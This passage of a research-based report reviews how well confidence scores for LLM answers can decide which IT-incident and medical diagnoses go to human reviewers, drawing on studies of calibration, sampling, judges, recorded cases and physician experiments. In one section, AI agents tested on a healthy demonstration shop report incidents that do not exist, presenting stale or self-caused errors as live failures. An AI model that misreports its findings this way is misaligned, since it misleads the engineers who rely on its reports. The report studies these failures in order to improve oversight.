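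The other uses only text. A small model called an encoder turns the evidence, question and answer into lists of numbers, and a classifier learns which combinations tend to go with errors. For example, it can learn that the LLM often fails on a certain kind of question.

| Method | Access needed | Extra computing per answer | Graded answers needed to build it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | Text only | Almost none | No |
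| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | Almost none | No |
| Judge | Text only | One more LLM call | No |
| Sampling | Text only | Several more full answers, plus the comparison | No |
| Internal-state classifier | The model's hidden state | Very little | Yes |
| Text-only classifier | Text only | One run of a small encoder | Yes |

Every method still needs some graded answers before anyone can choose a threshold sensibly.

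### One small model, 10,705 answers

Alves and Vermeersch compared all of these methods except sampling, which they left out because of its cost. Both work for Egen AI, the consultancy that funded the study. They used an LLM that is tiny by current standards, the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). They trained their classifiers on its answers to about 88,000 questions and tested every method on 10,705 others.

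About 98% of the test questions came from SQuAD, which supplies a passage that contains the answer. The rest were multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA about common misconceptions. Software marked a SQuAD answer correct if it contained the reference answer or nearly matched it. The model got 81% of all questions right.

The comparison also included Laya, a small model built to answer typed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, with a probability. The table's last three columns show coverage when answers that pass the gate must be at least 90%, 95% or 97% accurate.

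| Method | ROC-AUC | ECE | Resolution | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal-state classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
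| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated number | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The lowest expected calibration errors (ECEs) are all in the bottom half of the table. The stated number took only eight distinct values over the 10,705 answers and stayed close to the model's overall accuracy, so its ECE was low even though it barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The internal-state classifier had a high ECE because it was underconfident, and Platt scaling cut that from 0.22 to 0.006. After Platt scaling, no method had an ECE above about 0.02, so the remaining differences were in how well the methods ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

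The gap in ROC-AUC between 0.88 and 0.80 has a large effect on reviewers' work. With a 95% accuracy target, the internal-state classifier sends 38% of answers to reviewers, and 43% of those are wrong. The text-only classifier sends 77%, and 24% of those are wrong. Since 19% of all answers were wrong, its reviewers would find errors only slightly more often than if they picked answers at random. Even with the internal-state classifier, about 3% of all answers are wrong but not sent to reviewers, which is roughly one error in six.

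The result for token probabilities depends on which tokens are averaged. Alves and Vermeersch got a ROC-AUC of 0.80 when they averaged over only the short answer, but 0.64 when they included everything the model wrote, including a sentence of explanation and the formatting. An LLM's diagnosis usually comes with paragraphs of explanation, so a developer would first have to isolate the words that name the cause.

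The TruthfulQA subset had only 164 questions, and they came without a passage, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The judge had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.73), and the internal-state classifier had 0.62 (0.53 to 0.70). These intervals overlap too much to show which method is best. The model also got only about half of the questions right, when guessing would have got 45%. The study is therefore good evidence about finding answers in a text, but little evidence about answers from a model's own knowledge.

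### New kinds of questions

Alves and Vermeersch also applied their classifiers, without retraining, to six other question sets, on which the model was right 65% of the time. The internal-state classifier still ranked answers well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.82, but its threshold transferred less well. Answers that scored above 0.5 were 95% accurate on the original questions and 88% accurate on the new ones. Even with a new threshold, the share of answers it could pass at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, but no other method could pass more than 0.4%.

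All six new sets supplied a passage, as SQuAD does. Without passages, results for the same LLM were much worse in a study by Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They trained an ordinary internal-state classifier on general-knowledge questions, where its ROC-AUC was 0.77. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.65 on a second set and to 0.54, barely better than chance, on a set about obscure people and things.

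One likely reason is that such classifiers learn shortcuts. If the wrong answers in the training set happen to be longer, a classifier can do well by measuring length, then fail on questions where length is unrelated to correctness. Bhandari and colleagues removed this clue by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the classifier to detect whether the added word was right. Answers of any length then appear equally often under both labels, so length alone doesn't predict the label. The change raised ROC-AUC on the obscure questions from 0.54 to 0.65, which is still weak for a gate. It helped in five of six cases across three small models and two new question sets.

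*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that internal-state classifiers work reasonably well on new questions in the same field, but not consistently in other fields. A company that trained a classifier on database faults should therefore test it on network faults before relying on it for them.

What the classifier learned to detect also matters. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in chains of arithmetic. Their classifiers detected the corrupted steps almost perfectly, but those detections gave no useful information about whether the final answer was correct.

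Another weakness, more worrying for critical conclusions, is that a confidence score can miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently. In tests on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that an internal-state classifier was far better calibrated than the stated number but did not detect these errors. Sampling has the same weakness by design. If a tool labels a brain bleed a tension headache on every run, the answers agree completely and the mistake gets the highest possible score.

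### What repeated answers add

Sampling does well on ordinary errors. Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six public question sets and generated one main answer and 15 more for each question. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the best sampling score had a ROC-AUC of 0.88, while the best judge had 0.51, which is about chance. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the model was right 28% of the time overall, but 63% of the time when the best sampling score was above 0.6.

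No score was best on every question set. The lowest token probability in the answer worked very well on the general-knowledge questions but poorly on a set of school mathematics problems. A weighted average of several scores, with weights tuned on graded answers, came first or second on four of the six sets. The two LLMs were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long out of date. The judges' results are probably the most outdated, since a judge can only be as good as its underlying model.

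More recent models gave a similar result for sampling. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores at equal coverage by measuring what share of the withheld answers was wrong. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, the share was 59% with token probabilities and 85% with semantic entropy. In a gated system, reviewers would read the withheld answers, so their time would be much better spent with semantic entropy.

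In the same study, training the LLM to answer more accurately reduced its errors but often weakened its own confidence signals. A classifier newly fitted to the model's internal states largely made up for the loss. An organisation that fine-tunes its diagnostic model should therefore expect to rebuild its confidence score too.

Sampling takes a lot of computation with reasoning models because each extra answer repeats all the reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs less computation, using three open models and mostly multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They took the unweighted average of the model's stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that agreed. The table gives ROC-AUC for the two subjects closest to medicine and IT.

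| Score | Health | Computer science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number, one answer | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Both combined, two answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Both combined, eight answers | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Two answers scored on both agreement and stated confidence beat eight answers scored on agreement alone, with about a quarter of the compute. This is likely because two answers can only agree or disagree, and stated confidence helps distinguish among the many cases in which they agree. For a closed model that releases no probabilities, this method probably offers the best balance of performance and compute among those compared here, although at 0.76 many errors still receive high scores.

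### A judge in a working system

Judges did poorly in both of the larger comparisons, but those judges were weak models given generic questions. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful design at AWS. The system writes rules for detecting web requests meant to exploit a known software flaw. A bad rule could mark ordinary users as attackers.

The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests in the flaw's description and the probability that the rule targets something that merely tends to accompany the flaw. The system subtracts each probability from 1 and multiplies the results, so estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

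Garg and colleagues tested this score on 100 rules. They counted a rule as correct if more than 70% of the internet addresses it matched in real traffic had a record of malicious activity. The score had a ROC-AUC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17. They also drew a *reliability diagram*, which plots the share of correct rules at each level of confidence. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. A hundred rules are too few to measure calibration precisely, since even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance if the rules were spread evenly over ten bins.

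The judge was clearly more accurate when the prompt asked how likely the rule was to have problems than when it asked how likely the rule was to be right. It was also more accurate with specific questions than with generic ones. When the prompt asked the model that wrote the rule for its confidence, the number was always between 0.7 and 0.9 and did not usefully separate good rules from bad.

A judge can also give reasons, which a reviewer may find more useful than a number. Garg and colleagues compared the judge's reasons with those of human experts for nine rules. The reasons matched for six rules. For example, the judge and the experts both objected that a search pattern was too loose. For the other three, the judge was overconfident and missed limitations the experts had found. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that six matches out of nine are too few to rule out chance.

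In a separate trial on 50 software flaws, the system used the judge's scores to reject weak rules and the judge's explanations to rewrite them. It produced 67% fewer rules that wrongly flagged harmless traffic, without producing fewer good ones. The trial changed the scoring and the feedback together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the score alone. The same family of models wrote and judged the rules, which may have made the judge lenient. Security engineers still review every rule that passes the automated checks.

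### Stated numbers from frontier models

How well a 2-billion-parameter model rates its own answers is a poor guide to how well the largest models can. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

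These numbers do separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and if it had stated 0.827 for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.143. The test made this easier, though, because a quarter of its questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models stated about 25% confidence for these, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. In diagnosis, it is rarely this obvious that evidence is missing.

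Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. A newer model is not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's latest, had the worst score, 0.367. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on mathematical proofs and found an ECE of 0.27 for Gemini 3, although it was the second-best model at the task, and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. If calibration can change that much between neighbouring versions, an organisation needs to recheck its threshold whenever the supplier updates the model.

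Answering questions from documents is closer to diagnosis because the model has to find and combine evidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six frontier models 41 financial questions three times each, giving them folders of invented company documents. In the easier version, where the folder held only the relevant documents, 83% of the 123 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol were correct. The model stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 for every answer, so a gate with a threshold of 90 would have escalated none of them.

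The confidence scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more widely. It gave 97 answers a score of at least 90, and five of those were wrong. The same gate would have escalated the other 26, about a fifth of its answers, and caught eight of its 13 errors. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the gate would have escalated nearly a third of the answers that had a score and caught 14 of 23 errors.

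The samples are small, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong over details such as date format, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. In the harder version, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, this fell to about half, which is still far too many for a gate that relies on stated confidence alone.

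Recalibration can correct some overconfidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, 70% of its forecasts were correct, and when it stated 0.75, 44% were correct. Both confidence scores were much too high, but the higher score went with more accurate forecasts.

### Why short questions are not diagnoses

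A SQuAD question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and a program can check the reply by comparing a few words. Diagnoses often lack both advantages, so none of the results so far shows that a confidence score will work on incidents or patients.

The strongest method in the comparison by Alves and Vermeersch is the hardest to apply to diagnosis, because it was trained on about 88,000 graded answers. A company with 50 serious incidents a month would need more than 140 years to collect that many. Fewer might be enough, but Alves and Vermeersch did not test this, and grading each diagnosis takes an expert's time.

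*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 confidence scores on 583 cases in which the model had to name the illness without a list of options. The cases came from synthetic patient records, doctor–patient dialogues and medical licensing exams, and the best method depended on the source. Confidence numbers stated by the model beat token probabilities and sampling on the synthetic cases and the dialogues, but did poorly on the exam cases, where sampling was best. With the Llama 3.1 model, a score based on token entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.77 on the exam cases but 0.50, no better than chance, on the synthetic ones.

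In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of poisoning, which it wrote as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but once that was in place the rest of the word was almost certain, so the average probability was 0.754. Using the lowest token probability instead would have kept the confidence score low in this case.

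Sampling fails in a different way. If a patient reports only a fever, then flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible. But if flu was far more common than the others in the training data, the model may answer "flu" on every run. That perfect agreement reflects the training data and has little to do with this patient.

A model can also reach the correct diagnosis on too little evidence. Stomach pain and fever fit both food poisoning and appendicitis, so a model that names the right one from these symptoms alone has partly been lucky. Ren and colleagues built MedConf, a confidence score based on a direct check of the evidence. The LLM makes a diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about it and lists the symptoms a patient with that illness should have. It marks each symptom as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient has said, and states a confidence based on those marks.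 For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because several decisive symptoms were missing.

On the synthetic cases with Llama 3.1, MedConf's ROC-AUC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other scores. That average is easy to beat because it includes several near-useless methods. But MedConf also lists missing symptoms, which helps the reviewer decide what to ask the patient next even when the score is wrong.

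## Tests on recorded IT incidents and patient cases

Recorded cases resemble daily work more closely than short questions do. Researchers give an LLM the evidence from a past incident or patient case and compare its diagnosis with the cause settled on by the people who handled it. In computing, researchers can also break a test system on purpose, so they know the cause for certain.

### Scores based on past incidents

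MedConf checks a diagnosis against medical texts. No textbook covers the faults of one company's computer services, so PACE-LM, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, checks a proposed root cause against the company's own past incidents. It works in four steps:

1. A search program finds the past incidents whose descriptions are most like the new one, about 15 on average, together with their known causes.
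2. GPT-4 reads the new incident and the past ones, but not the proposed cause. It writes several short analyses of whether the past incidents give it enough to judge by, and after each one it answers yes or no several times. The share of yes answers is the *evidence rating*.
3. GPT-4 then reads the proposed cause too. It rates whether the cause contains false information, whether the past incidents support it, and whether it is detailed enough to guide an engineer. The average is the *cause rating*.
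4. A fitting step turns the two ratings into one confidence score. It uses 2,000 incidents with known causes and picks the conversion with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

The evidence rating is there because an LLM will rate a cause even when it has little evidence. When the evidence rating was low, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 3,000 other incidents. For causes that GPT-4 itself proposed, the cause rating alone had an ECE of 0.261. Fitting reduced this to 0.157, and adding the evidence rating reduced it to 0.082. Across five ways of producing the proposed causes, the ECE ranged from 0.053 to 0.084 for the full method and from 0.261 to 0.459 for the unfitted cause rating.

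A low ECE is weak evidence here, because the fitting step directly optimises for it. More convincingly, people who compared the causes scoring above 0.8 with the real ones judged 86% of them clearly or very similar. Only 43% of all GPT-4's proposed causes were correct, so a high score did pick out better diagnoses. However, the two percentages come from different graders, and an organisation planning a gate would also need to know how many incidents score that high.

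For the other results, GPT-4 decided whether a proposed cause matched the real one, using the cut-off that agreed best with human graders on a separate set. GPT-4 therefore both rated the confidence and marked the answers, and in one of the five set-ups it had also proposed the causes. If it made the same mistakes in these roles, the score would look better than it is.

Two of the examples suggest where such a score helps. In one, machines became unreachable after an operating-system upgrade. The LLM's diagnosis was outdated firmware, a plausible explanation, but the real cause was a bug in how the operating system assigns processors to groups. In the other, which got a high score, the LLM correctly described a known problem with machines that lose contact after a restart. PACE-LM can confirm a recurring fault from its archive of about 98,000 incidents. A new kind of fault has no close match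 there, so it should get a low evidence rating and go to a person. A company with a few hundred past incidents would probably have to escalate much more often.

### A label that measures thoroughness

Senja and colleagues' ARGUS diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across many machines. In an early version, the LLM generated its own confidence score. The team dropped the score because it was poorly calibrated and changed between runs on the same fault.

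The rule that now sets the label counts successful data queries and three other kinds of source: written procedures, similar past incidents, and background notes on the system. If every query succeeded and at least two kinds of source contributed, the label is "Very High". If some queries failed but at least 60% succeeded, and at least one kind of source contributed, it is "High". If fewer than 60% succeeded, the label is at most "Medium".

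One of the ten faults that Senja and colleagues created was a program that kept crashing and restarting. ARGUS made six queries, all six succeeded, and all three kinds of source contributed, so the rule gives "Very High". But the diagnosis missed a configuration file that the program depended on, and an experienced engineer marked it as only partly correct. Applying the rule to all ten faults gives these labels:

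| Fault | Queries that succeeded | Other kinds of source | Label | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High error rate | 20 of 20 | 3 | Very High | Partly correct |
| Crashing program | 6 of 6 | 3 | Very High | Partly correct |
| Machine not responding | 7 of 11 | 3 | High | Fully correct |
| Storage filling up | 7 of 8 | 3 | High | Fully correct |
| Message store out of step with its copy | 11 of 13 | 1 | High | Fully correct |
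| Five other faults | All | 3 | Very High | Fully correct |

Both flawed diagnoses have the top label, and all three diagnoses with the lower label are fully correct. The ROC-AUC is 0.31, which is worse than chance. Ten cases, each run once, are far too few to show that the label ranks flawed diagnoses above correct ones, but there is no evidence in them that it measures correctness. The label is also only a rough measure of how complete the evidence was. In the storage case, the only failed query came after ARGUS had found the cause, but it still lowered the label.

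The label also does not cover the recommended repair. In one of the "Very High" cases, ARGUS's diagnosis was fully correct, but the command it suggested looked for a software image in the wrong online registry.

A rule of this kind does have advantages over PACE-LM. It needs no record of past outcomes, anyone can recompute it, and it shows when ARGUS lacked permission to see something. Several engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower a confidence label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. A gate could use the label in the same way, to escalate a diagnosis when queries have failed but not to skip review because the search was complete.

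### Leaving a case open

PACE-LM and ARGUS both score a finished diagnosis. Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe a system that can also stop without settling on one. A coordinating LLM proposes several root causes and splits each into claims that the data can test. Other LLMs, each responsible for one area such as storage or networks, mark a claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The coordinator then ranks the causes:

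score of a cause = sum over its claims of (supporting verdicts − contradicting verdicts)

This number only ranks the causes and is not a probability. JustDiag marks a case as resolved if the leading cause has strong support, enough of its claims have been checked, and no important conflict or gap remains. Otherwise it can mark the case as provisionally resolved, look for more evidence, or mark the case as stalled and list the remaining causes with the next check to make.

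Bi and colleagues ran JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. An LLM judge scored the final answer by comparing it with an account written by the data centre's engineers. It separately scored the process on how well the record linked conclusions to evidence and dealt with alternatives, contradictions and uncertainty. The comparison system was the same software without the claim-by-claim record.

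| | JustDiag | Same system without the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer score | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Process score | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Completed cases | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |

The process score rose partly because the judge gave higher scores to the kind of record that JustDiag is designed to keep. The answer score is better evidence that checking claims one by one helps.

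In one stalled case, a server received a flood of connections, became overloaded and showed disk trouble. The comparison system marked the case as resolved and gave the disk as the cause. JustDiag left the diagnosis open. It ranked an application overwhelmed by connections as the most likely cause, listed two other possible causes, and identified the check that would distinguish between them. An engineer taking over from JustDiag would have known where to look next, whereas the comparison system's answer could have led to a pointless disk repair.

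But a gate that passes every "resolved" case could let through many wrong or incomplete diagnoses. JustDiag gave 61 of the 66 cases that status, and the average answer score was 57.7. In a smaller trial on ten cases, Bi and colleagues removed the links between findings and evidence. The process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the answer score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. An LLM can evidently write a fairly good account of an incident without showing the evidence for it, which makes the account hard for a reviewer to check.

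### Signs of bad reasoning

A gate could also use the record of an investigation if certain mistakes in it tend to precede wrong answers. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes in investigations of 300 faults from two test applications. The study ran six open-weight models 48,000 times in total and asked for three possible root causes each time.

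The accuracy figures are out of date, since the models tested, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, were well behind the best ones even then. At best, one of the three guesses had the right location and fault type in 36% of cases on the easier application and 9% on the harder one. Later tests with commercial models report much better results, such as ARGUS naming ten out of ten root causes. But these tests used far fewer and probably easier faults, so they do not show how well current models would do on Riddell and colleagues' 300 faults.

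The list of mistakes may last longer. Riddell and colleagues sorted them into 16 types and had GPT-5 label about 3,000 records of the models' reasoning. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these and largely agreed with the labels. Four types had the clearest link with wrong answers:

- settling on one cause early and neglecting others
- repeating steps without making progress
- picking evidence arbitrarily
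- keeping a belief after later evidence contradicts it

When one of these errors was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. A second LLM could check for them and escalate the diagnosis, but someone would first have to test whether newer models make the same errors.

The same study gives a reason to doubt confidence labels that rise with the amount of evidence. Riddell and colleagues withheld one kind of data at a time. The models were worse at locating the fault without measurements and worse at identifying its type without logs, but they often did better without traces, the records of calls between services. The traces were long and noisy, and the models focused on them too much and on other clues too little. A rule like the one in ARGUS would raise confidence after a successful search of such data.

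### A cause for an incident that did not exist

All these tests began with a real fault, but in daily use some alerts are false and the correct diagnosis is that nothing is wrong. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, included that situation when they tested four AI agents on a demonstration online shop with 24 services. The researchers work for Causely, which sells the remedy they tested.

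Each agent answered six questions while the payment service was broken and three while the shop was healthy. Two of those three questions falsely stated that the checkout was producing error alerts. Two agents passed this part of the test. The other two, OpenAI's Codex and a version of HolmesGPT running on Claude Sonnet, each invented an incident in two of their three answers.

The agents based their invented incidents on real data. Codex found refused connections in the checkout logs, traced them to a restart of another service 74 minutes earlier, and reported these old errors as a current incident. HolmesGPT tried to test the connection to the checkout, but the test failed because a program was missing from the agent's own workspace. It concluded that the checkout was not responding and described how the failure had spread to other services. A reviewer who only confirmed that the log entries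 existed would have missed Codex's mistake. To catch it, the reviewer needed to check whether customers were having trouble at that moment.

Causely's product keeps a live map of how services depend on each other and how faults spread. An agent can query it for the likely root cause, and the result can be that there is none. With the product, answers that reported a nonexistent incident fell from four in 12 to one in 12. When answers about the broken shop are included, wrong answers fell from seven in 36 to one in 36.

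The mechanism is plausible, because the agents without it had no clear point at which to stop. Claude Code invented no incidents, but it still spent nearly four times as long on the healthy shop as on the broken one. However, the seller chose the questions, the fault and the marking rules. The test also used only one kind of fault and mostly small models, and it included no significance tests. Dalal and colleagues report a 67% rate of false alarms for two agents, but this is two answers out of three. The test shows that agents can invent incidents, but it is too small to show how often they do or how much the product would help elsewhere.

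None of the confidence measures above has an obvious defence against this error. HolmesGPT had almost no failed queries, so the ARGUS rule would probably have labelled its invented incidents high confidence. PACE-LM might even treat a similar real incident in the archive as support for an invented one.

### Unsafe diagnoses of hospital patients

The largest of the medical tests used patients from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a busy public hospital in Johannesburg. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on the notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports of 300 inpatients. Pairs of senior specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient. The study also scored the diagnoses recorded by the ward's doctors.

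A jury of three LLMs compared each diagnosis with the reference and rated its safety from 1 to 5, based on how much harm a patient might suffer if doctors acted on it instead of the reference. A rating of 1 meant that critical harm, such as death or severe permanent damage, was likely, and 2 meant that major harm was probable.

Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of diagnoses fell in the low-safety range. The ward's rate was 20% in a roughly random group of 139 patients and 23% in a group of 161 whom the researchers picked because the ward and the models disagreed. On these figures, even the worst model had a lower rate of dangerous diagnoses than the ward, and the best model's rate was about half the ward's.

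The share of diagnoses rated dangerous depends heavily on the judge and the cut-off. The jury was about one point stricter than the human specialists, so Bassett and colleagues adjusted its ratings to match 330 of the specialists' ratings. After that adjustment, and with a stricter cut-off for what counted as dangerous, fewer than 3% of diagnoses were in the low range for every model and for the ward, and the difference between models and doctors almost disappeared.

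It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The text says they are based on the safety rating, but the table listing them describes a combined score, with safety and the main diagnosis weighted at 40% each and the list of alternative diagnoses at 20%. Ward notes often contained no such list, so under a combined score the doctors would lose points for omitting it, even if they had not endangered a patient.

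The two Claude models also returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of patients, because they accepted at most 100 images per request. The percentages reported for these models exclude the remaining patients. In a hospital, someone would have to notice the missing diagnoses, which would mostly be for the patients with the most scans.

Bassett and colleagues conclude that hospitals need signals of uncertainty, escalation of risky cases and monitoring of unsafe outputs after launch. These recommendations are sensible, but the study's safety rating does not account for the models' confidence, so readers cannot tell from it whether a confidence gate would have stopped the dangerous diagnoses.

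### Errors that are both harmful and confident

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes confidence in its measure of safety. The study used 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, which are simpler than patient records but allow exact definitions. A radiologist marked in advance which wrong options could lead to real harm, delay or serious mismanagement if someone acted on them. Choosing one of these options is a *high-risk error*.

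An answer shows *dangerous overconfidence* if it is a high-risk error with a confidence score of at least 0.80. The score measures how consistently the model picks the same option across samples. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 would let all these errors through, so the rate of dangerous overconfidence is the share of all questions on which a high-risk error gets past the gate.

Wind and colleagues tested 34 models with different kinds of supporting evidence. The last column below shows the rate of dangerous overconfidence divided by the rate of high-risk errors.

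| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | Share of high-risk errors that pass the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| Clean evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
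| Several searches and a written summary | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |

Clean evidence cut dangerous overconfidence from 8.0% to 1.6%. Clinicians wrote this evidence for each question knowing the correct answer, so a hospital could not expect a larger reduction. Ordinary searches gave much smaller gains. The version with several searches was more accurate than the version with one, but it was dangerously overconfident at least as often as with no evidence.

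The last column suggests that clean evidence helped by preventing errors. It hardly improved the confidence score's ability to detect the harmful errors that remained, and about six in ten of these would still have passed the gate. An organisation that gives its tool better evidence can therefore expect fewer dangerous mistakes, but it should not assume that the gate will catch a larger share of the rest.

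Asking more models would not have helped much either. On the 15 most dangerous questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a harmful option when they had no evidence. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three and took a majority vote. Without evidence, all three models picked the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. Errors this concentrated are easier to find in advance, so a hospital could test its tool on known dangerous confusions and send those diagnoses to a doctor whatever their confidence score.

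### What recorded cases leave out

Each of these tests needs a correct answer, and experts do not always agree on one. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to decide the 20 cases on which the models and the specialist pairs disagreed most. Against those decisions, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original pairs, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably mistakes in the reference diagnoses. The result does not show that the models are better than specialists in general, because the senior specialists could see the models' diagnoses, which may have influenced them, and the 20 cases were those where the pairs were most likely to be wrong.

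Experts also disagree about whether a diagnosis is safe. When a second group of specialists rated 30 of the same diagnoses for safety, the correlation with the original ratings was only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Experts can disagree about computer faults too, even ones that researchers created themselves. In the ARGUS test, two raters marked the diagnosis of the crashing program as fully correct before the experienced engineer lowered the mark. Such disagreements limit how low an error rate a test can confirm. If 5% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a tool that was always right would appear to be wrong 5% of the time, so the test could not confirm an error rate of 1%.

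Recorded cases are also simpler than live ones. Bassett and colleagues left out patients whose records lacked an essential test, such as a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia, though such patients would come up in daily use. For the patients they kept, doctors had already chosen which tests to order, which is part of diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues used only one fault at a time, but real faults can overlap.

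In the Johannesburg study, the researchers at first accidentally supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read. The models still returned diagnoses, but most models' diagnoses were of lower quality. The team discovered the problem only while analysing the 20 disputed cases, and then ran everything again. In a working hospital, a fault like that could continue for months unless someone checked what the tool was receiving.

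Finally, no doctor or engineer acted on any of these diagnoses. Suppose 10 in 100 diagnoses are dangerous and a doctor reviews all 100. If the doctor catches 80% of the dangerous ones, two remain, and at 30%, seven remain. The doctor may also reject correct diagnoses, or think less carefully about a case after reading a fluent answer. The ward doctors in Johannesburg worked without an LLM, so we can't tell from their record whether they would have made fewer dangerous diagnoses with one.

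## Controlled experiments with experts who check AI diagnoses

In a controlled experiment, researchers know whether each AI diagnosis is right and can record how an expert responds to it, so they can measure how many errors the expert catches. Researchers need this number for the threshold formula and cannot get it from recorded cases. The participants in the experiments below were medical staff. Engineers may behave differently, since they can often test a proposed cause before acting on it.

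### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

An expert who disagrees with an AI can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice. Researchers measure them separately:

- *Adoption* is how often experts who were wrong at first switch to the AI's correct answer.
- *Resistance* is how often experts who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

Someone who always deferred to the AI would have 100% adoption and no resistance. Someone who ignored it would have the reverse.

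In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with CORA, a system in which an LLM answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% before seeing CORA's answer to 82.6% after.

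The published counts are enough to work out what happened in every combination:

| Physician at first | CORA | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians adopted the AI's diagnosis in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where adopting it was the right choice, and resisted it in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where resisting was right. They were not deferring blindly, but they chose wrongly in about a third of the cases of each kind.

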